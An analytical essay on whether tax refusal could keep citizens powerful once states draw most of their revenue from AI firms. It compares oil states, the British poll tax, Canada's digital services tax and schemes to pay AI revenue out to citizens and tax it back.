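Evidence from oil states only partly supports the idea that governments share power because they need people's money. Oil revenue mostly helps rulers who already answer to nobody, and there is little evidence that it does so by letting them tax people less. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and the Congo, two of the essays' examples, differ in too many ways to prove anything about oil or minerals. The reply cited historical research, including Miguel Centeno's account of nineteenth-century Peru, which relied on selling guano (bird droppings used as fertiliser) and so never built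 a tax system that reached most Peruvians.

Some versions of the argument overstate how poor people are in oil states. Irwin and colleagues are badly wrong about Oman when they write that most people there, and in Venezuela and Saudi Arabia, live in abject poverty. Oman's child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, according to the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Equatorial Guinea had about the same resource income per person, but its infant mortality was still 109 per thousand. Eibl and Hertog explain such differences by arguing that rulers who faced a credible threat of revolt built welfare states out of fear. Omanis therefore had some power over their ruler without paying tax.

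Drago and Laine doubt that people could rely on this once AI is powerful. A ruler who makes a promise under threat can break it later, and better surveillance and cheap armed drones would make revolts easier to crush. So the argument depends on AI replacing the police and soldiers, as well as on lost tax revenue.

*Is progress inevitable* lists groups that society treats well although they have little power, such as indigenous peoples with special land rights and the very old. It also lists resource economies with inclusive institutions, including Norway, Canada and Iceland. These examples are limited evidence of how a government would treat its people if it needed almost none of them, because nobody has yet seen such a government. The very old can vote, and so can their children. Indigenous peoples hold their rights in states whose other citizens still work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers.

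### How much AI money a state would get

Taxes on AI may also fail to replace the taxes people pay now. *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base* (Ieong, Saputra and colleagues) simulates an average OECD country over ten years in six scenarios. Total tax revenue stays roughly flat in the best scenario and falls by up to 15% in the worst. The decline reaches 28% when the cost of supporting displaced workers is included. Most OECD countries tax wages more heavily than profits, so they lose revenue when income shifts from wages to profits. If the profits go to a company based abroad, they lose all the revenue from that income.

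*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) reaches a gloomier result than the American study in which AI improved the federal budget in every scenario. Part of the difference is probably that the United States is home to the leading AI firms, while the 2026 paper models a country more like Britain, which buys its AI from abroad. The model represents this difference with one number, the share of AI that foreigners own.

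Tax rates matter as well. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) gives a simple formula for what happens when part of ordinary capital income turns into AI profits:

change in fiscal pressure = −(tax rate on AI profits − tax rate on ordinary capital income) × AI profits as a share of output

Suppose AI profits make up 10% of output and the government taxes ordinary capital income at 25%. Taxing AI profits at 35% would ease the pressure on its budget by 1% of output, while collecting only 15% would increase it by the same amount. The second case is plausible because the big technology companies currently pay far below the standard rate.

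A government in that position would need its remaining taxpayers more. If its revenue had already fallen by 15% while its welfare bill was rising, losing another 3% to tax refusal would do more damage than it would today. Tax refusal could therefore become more effective for a few years before it became useless, at least in countries that import their AI.

### Three budgets

The formula from the beginning, share of revenue lost = s × p × (1 − c), lets us compare three hypothetical states. In each, refusers withhold 30% of what citizens owe directly (p = 0.3), and the government later recovers half of the withheld money (c = 0.5). The first state gets most of its revenue from direct payments by its citizens. The second gets 95% from consumption taxes that shops collect and the rest from a household charge. The third gets 90% from AI firms and 10% from its citizens.

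| Main source of revenue | Handed over by citizens (s) | Revenue lost | Loss if everyone refused and the state recovered nothing | Rise in other taxes needed to fill the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' direct payments | 80% | 12% | 80% | 60% |
| Consumption taxes | 5% | 0.75% | 5% | 0.8% |
| AI firms | 10% | 1.5% | 10% | 1.7% |

The right-hand column shows how easily each government could replace the money. A state that depends on direct payments would have to raise its few other taxes by more than half, while one that depends on AI firms could raise a 30% tax on them to 30.5%.

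The table also shows that withholding, rather than AI, would be the main cause of this weakness. With the same p and c, a refusal would cost the American government about 3% of its revenue today, because employers already withhold most taxes. Before withholding came in during the 1940s, it would have cost 12%. Moving to AI money would halve today's loss.

Shoppers can also put pressure on a state that relies on consumption taxes by buying less. If they buy a tenth less of everything it taxes, revenue falls by 9.5%, over twelve times the loss from the refusal in the table. A boycott could hurt an AI-funded state too. If households buy a fifth of what the AI firms sell and cut their purchases in half, a tax on those sales brings in 10% less, and the state loses 9% of its revenue. Such a boycott would be lawful, like the Indian boycott of foreign cloth. But people who depend on AI for their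 work, medical advice or schooling would find it hard to keep up for long, and it would barely affect firms that sell mostly to other businesses.

### Enforcement without clerks

Tax refusal also works by making a government spend time and money on enforcement. Britain's councils struggled with the poll tax because they had to find, summon and chase millions of people who each owed a few hundred pounds. An AI system could do much of this for almost nothing. It could match names to addresses, find bank accounts, send each debtor a personal letter and order a deduction from their pay. If recovering a £300 debt costs £2 instead of £200, even a £20 debt is worth pursuing.

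Kulveit and colleagues point out that even basic state functions such as tax collection depend on most people complying willingly, because constant coercion costs too much. Cheap automated enforcement would reduce that dependence. A government rich in AI revenue might also enforce at a loss, as Israel did in Beit Sahour, to keep the refusal from spreading.

Refusers would have AI too, and it could help them most in court. Most poll tax refusers did not contest their summonses, because they had jobs and did not know the law. An AI assistant could write an individual defence for each refuser. A million 20-minute hearings would take about 333,000 hours. A judge who sits six hours a day, 220 days a year, hears cases for 1,320 hours, so the hearings would occupy about 250 judges for a year.

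That limit would last only as long as the law gave each debtor time before a human judge. Magistrates in the poll tax years got through millions of cases by denying people that time. Kulveit and colleagues expect that AI could also take over part of judges' work. An AI court could decide a million contested cases in a day. Anyone who wants to keep tax refusal possible therefore has more reason to defend the right to a human hearing than to worry about the number of clerks.

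Seizing belongings would remain slow until robots could do it, but a government that could take money directly from people's bank accounts would rarely need to.

### Whether the state would still tax its citizens

A government with plenty of AI revenue might prefer to stop taxing people, because taxes that bring in a tenth of its budget may cause most of its trouble with voters. Alaska abolished its income tax once oil money arrived, and Loudoun County cut its property tax rate. In 1855, when guano revenue could fund the state, Peru abolished a tax that fell most heavily on the poor. People welcome such cuts, but they can't protest by withholding a tax that no longer exists.

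A state funded by AI would still have reasons to keep some taxes. It may tax cigarettes, fuel or city traffic to discourage their use, or tax large fortunes to limit inequality. It may also want a working tax office in case the AI money falls away. Clements Markham, a British writer on Peru, complained in 1883 that "a wise government would have treated this source of revenues as temporary", in a passage quoted in the discussion of *The Intelligence Curse*.

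If enough people refused to pay a tax meant to change behavior, they would defeat its purpose without threatening an AI-funded government's budget. For example, if a million drivers openly refused to pay a charge for entering a city, the lost money would matter little to the government, but the streets would fill with traffic again.

### Public refusal and defection

Open refusal can still show that people no longer accept a government, even when the tax is as minor as India's salt tax. In principle, citizens of an AI-funded state could show this by refusing any small charge they pay directly.

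Refusers would first have to learn how many others were refusing, as poll tax refusers could from the newspapers. A government that collects taxes automatically can keep those figures secret. It could also fake evidence that the neighbours had paid, as officials did at Bardoli, and AI would let it do this for every household, using familiar names and voices. Kulveit and colleagues add that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it before the government came under any pressure. If so, the authorities could freeze the accounts of a campaign's first fifty organisers before most people had heard of the campaign.

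AI would weaken defection by officials and soldiers more than any other effect of tax refusal. At Bardoli headmen resigned, and in Myanmar civil servants walked out. Software doing their jobs would have no ties to a community and could not be pressured by shunning. According to Kulveit and colleagues, police and soldiers restrain a government because they may refuse an order, or let the government fall if it harms the people they come from. Automating their work weakens both restraints. Myanmar's generals could do without many of their officials but still needed soldiers, whereas a government with automated forces might need neither.

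Drago and Laine offer an older example of weapons changing who holds power. Bronze was scarce, so small groups of chariot-riding warriors could dominate the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many ordinary men, and power spread more widely. Cheap drones could spread power as iron did if anyone can build them, or concentrate it if only a state can run them in large numbers.

Some people would remain hard to replace for a while, such as the engineers who run the AI systems and the technicians who keep data centres supplied with electricity. Like Kuwait's oil workers, they could threaten the state's income by stopping work. But they would be few and well paid, and might have little in common with a retired teacher who objects to a tax.

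### Whether votes would be enough

Politicians can also defect, as Conservative MPs did over the poll tax, and this depends more on elections than on taxes. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, responds to fears of disempowerment by pointing out that people will keep "the power to vote, elect representatives, and regulate AI". This has some support from Virginia's data-centre counties, where supervisors turned against new data centres because voters wanted them to, even though the industry funded a large part of the counties' budgets.

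Kulveit and colleagues accept that elections might continue, but they argue that politicians would increasingly rely on AI to write and interpret laws. They also argue that a government would have less to lose by rolling back people's rights once it no longer needed their taxes. This is plausible over decades, but they do not estimate how long it would take. In a country with working courts and elections, a government that wanted to abolish them would still have to overcome voters' opposition first.

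*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that people could deal with such problems as they appear, and guesses that this slow loss of control is a tenth as likely as a small group seizing extreme power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* similarly thought that AI-assisted coups, propaganda and lobbying were more likely than a lack of economic power to disempower people. Its authors replied that coups and lobbying become much easier once people have lost their economic role. Both sides may be right, because coup plotters have less to fear from a general strike if nobody's work is needed.

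Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios describe a society heading for disaster with hardly any organised opposition. He argues that every feedback loop in *Gradual Disempowerment* makes things worse, although people who see a threat usually organise against it. They may act on the expectation alone, as bank customers do when they rush to withdraw their money because they believe the bank will fail.

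This is a good reason to doubt that people would wait quietly until their taxes no longer mattered. Workers who expect to lose their jobs and their influence within five years have a reason to refuse, strike and vote now. Jedlička identifies ways a backlash might arise but does not show that one would succeed. Many people would also have to agree on the danger while the technology was still making some of them richer.

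### Tax taken out of state payments

If AI took most jobs, many people would live on payments from the state, and they could not refuse to pay tax on that income because the state would deduct the tax before paying them. For example, with a grant of $20,000 a year taxed at 20%, the state would keep $4,000 and pay each person $16,000. Ireland has already allowed its tax office to deduct unpaid property tax from welfare payments.

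Employers withhold tax from wages in much the same way, but a worker in a dispute with the government still gets paid by the employer. Someone who lives on a state grant also depends on the government for the other $16,000. Officials in the West Bank could deny a tax refuser a driving licence, while an AI-funded state could stop the refuser's entire income. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that redistribution would give the state "economic leverage over humans", whereas in the past people had some leverage over the state.

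In the formula, s falls to zero for these people, and p would probably fall for everyone else, because more people would be afraid to take part. Refusing the grant itself would save the government money instead of putting pressure on it. If a million people sent back their $16,000, the government would be $16 billion better off.

People with income from elsewhere would be in a stronger position, because a family that owned shares, land or a business could live without the grant and might still pay some tax directly. People would have more power in an economy where most of them owned some of the capital than in one where they lived on grants, even if their incomes were the same.

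### AI firms as the new refusers

In a state funded by AI, the power to withhold money from the government would pass to the companies that provide it. In the example above, AI firms provide 90% of the budget, or 9% each if there are ten firms of equal size. If one firm delayed its payment, it would withhold six times as much money as the citizens' refusal in the table. Its board of directors could decide to do so in an afternoon, without the coordination among millions of people that the citizens' refusal would require.

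A large company would rarely refuse outright to pay tax, because the state could seize its data centres and prosecute its directors. It could instead dispute the bill in court for years, report its profits in another country or put its next servers there. Software is among the easiest kinds of wealth to move, so Bates and Lien's theory suggests that such a company would win concessions.

AI firms could withhold their services as well as their taxes. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, warns that a few dominant firms could in effect strike against a whole country by cutting off access to AI systems it depends on. A country whose hospitals, banks and ministries all ran on one company's models might drop a tax rather than risk losing them. This threat depends on these firms having little competition. If a country can switch to a model that anyone can download, a company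 that went on strike would mostly just lose customers.

Carvalho also explores, but does not predict, an extreme scenario in which the leading firms become partners of the security services in the United States and China. Their home governments would then have strong control over these firms, and other countries would have to deal with both the firm and the government behind it.

Canada has had a similar experience with American technology companies. In 2024 it passed a 3% tax on the revenue large firms earn from Canadian users through online marketplaces, social media and advertising. The first payments were due on 30 June 2025 and covered revenue since 2022, so American companies faced a bill of about $2 billion. On 27 June President Trump broke off trade talks because of the tax. Two days later Canada announced that it would withdraw the tax, and the talks resumed.

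Canada's budget watchdog had expected the tax to raise C$7.2 billion over five years, or roughly 0.3% of federal revenue. About three-quarters of Canada's exports went to the United States, so the government was risking far more than it hoped to collect. The concession gained Canada little, because in August the United States raised its general tariff on Canadian goods not covered by the continental trade agreement to 35%. The companies had lobbied against the tax, but they did not have to refuse to pay it, because the US government made the threat for them.

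In June 2026 Trump threatened a 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposes a digital services tax on American companies. Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026) reports that the tariff would override existing trade deals. Stan's *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes* (2026) reports that the threat came a day after the European Union ratified a trade deal with the United States, and that the EU did not give way. In July the United States followed with an investigation of European trade practices, which CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* links to fines on technology companies.

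These threats do not always work. More than a dozen countries had digital services taxes by then, Xinhua notes, and the Supreme Court had struck down one of Trump's main legal grounds for tariffs in February. The European Union is also a much larger market than Canada, and losing it would be costly for American companies.

But European governments disagree about an EU-wide digital tax. In November 2026, while they were discussing the EU's next long-term budget, the US State Department again rejected any such tax. *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Ireland opposed it too. Ireland has an obvious reason, since it relies heavily on a few multinationals, and any state in that position may end up defending those firms against its neighbours.

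A country's own customers can also help a firm avoid tax. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* cites the American entrepreneur Palmer Luckey, who argues that a tax on AI use would mainly make foreign models more attractive and give the government a way to monitor people's use of AI. Basing the tax on where the customer lives reduces the advantage of foreign models but increases the monitoring, because someone has to check what each customer uses.

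The public has none of this power. A firm that threatens to leave will ask for lower taxes or looser rules, but has no particular reason to ask for fair elections.

### Public ownership

One remedy is to make the public a part-owner of the AI companies. In *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026) favour doing this through a tax. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes their idea as an equity tax, paid in shares. A company worth $500 billion that owed 2% would give the public shares worth $10 billion, even if it had no profits.

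Owning shares in the firms would weaken their power to refuse the state. A company can shift its reported profits to another country, but a shareholder still owns part of the company wherever those profits appear. A government with enough votes on the board could also stop the company from moving.

If the government held the shares, citizens would gain no power to refuse, because the dividends would go straight to the treasury. The government would then need citizens' taxes even less. Norway's oil fund works this way, and Norwegians control it through elections.

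Citizens could have more power to refuse tax if each held shares personally and the companies paid dividends into their accounts. The government would then have to tax them to get some of that money. For the power to be real, the law would also have to stop companies from withholding tax on dividends, and people would have to keep their shares. After Russia handed out privatisation vouchers in 1992, many people sold theirs cheaply, and a small group of businessmen ended up with much of the country's industry. A ban on selling would prevent this, but people would then be unable to sell their shares in an emergency.

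### Dividends fixed in law

A law or constitution could instead promise every citizen a fixed share of AI revenue. Citizens could then sue if the government paid too little, and everyone could see whether the money had arrived.

A dividend does not give citizens anything to withhold. Alaskans could fight the cut to their 2016 dividend in court and at the polls, but they could not withhold money they had never received. A constitutional guarantee would be stronger than a dividend that depends on a yearly vote, but it would still depend on judges to apply it and officials to obey them. Kuwait's emir suspended parts of the constitution in 2024 without losing any oil revenue.

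In Carvalho's extreme scenario, the powerful have no incentive to support a universal basic income once they no longer depend on other people's work. If that risk is real, the timing of the law that establishes the dividend matters a good deal. Irwin and colleagues argue that countries should pass AI taxes before their governments lose the incentive to do so, and their argument applies at least as much to laws that distribute the revenue.

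### Paying the money out and taxing it back

Todd Moss and colleagues at the Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, proposed a scheme for oil-rich countries that is meant to strengthen the fiscal bargain. The government would pay some or all of its oil revenue to citizens in equal, regular amounts, and tax those payments as ordinary income. It would then have to build a tax office and persuade people to pay, and people could see how much of the country's money it was taking from them.

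If the scheme were applied to AI, a country of a million people might collect $10 billion from AI firms and pay each person $10,000. It would then tax each person $5,000 and run the government on the $5 billion this raises. The whole budget would come from citizens' taxes, so s is 1. If 30% of people refuse to pay and the government recovers nothing, it loses $1.5 billion, or 30% of its budget.

The refusal would probably not last beyond the next payment. The government could deduct the unpaid $5,000 from each refuser's next $10,000, which would bring c close to 1. The IRS already does something similar in Alaska, where an automated programme deducts unpaid federal tax from people's oil dividends. The government could also withhold $1.5 billion before paying anyone, which would cut everybody's payment by 15%. The government could then blame the refusers, much as Labour councillors blamed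 poll tax refusers for their neighbours' higher bills.

The formula is misleading here because it counts the money as the citizens' own, when the government held it first and could decide not to hand it over. Unless something prevents the government from keeping the money, its real dependence on citizens is zero.

A stricter design would send the AI firms' taxes to a separate fund that the government could not borrow from or direct. The fund would pay citizens in full, without deducting any tax they owed, and the tax office would have to bill them afterwards. People could then refuse for longer than one payment, and the government would be short of money while they did. It could still end the arrangement by changing the law or sending the police to the fund's offices. But it would have to do this openly, and the delay would give people time to go to court or vote.

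Even if the government withheld the tax under the scheme, a payslip showing $10,000 paid and $5,000 taken would let people see what the state costs them. As in the Indonesian experiment, that might make them more willing to monitor the government, but it would not let them cut off its money.

Drago and Laine expect institutional remedies such as these to be unstable on their own, because a government that does not need people will keep finding reasons to weaken them. So they also propose developing technology that keeps people useful at work for as long as possible, and later spreads ownership of AI widely. Useful workers can strike, which might put more pressure on a government than tax refusal does, since employers deduct workers' taxes from their pay. But they accept that fewer and fewer people will be able to compete with AI, so this remedy mainly gains time.

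Kulveit and colleagues similarly call taxes and limits on AI stopgaps. The more money such rules cost companies, the more reason companies have to get around them, and a country that adopts them alone may fall behind one that does not. A fund that pays out billions every year would face the same pressure in every budget from ministers who want to spend the money themselves.
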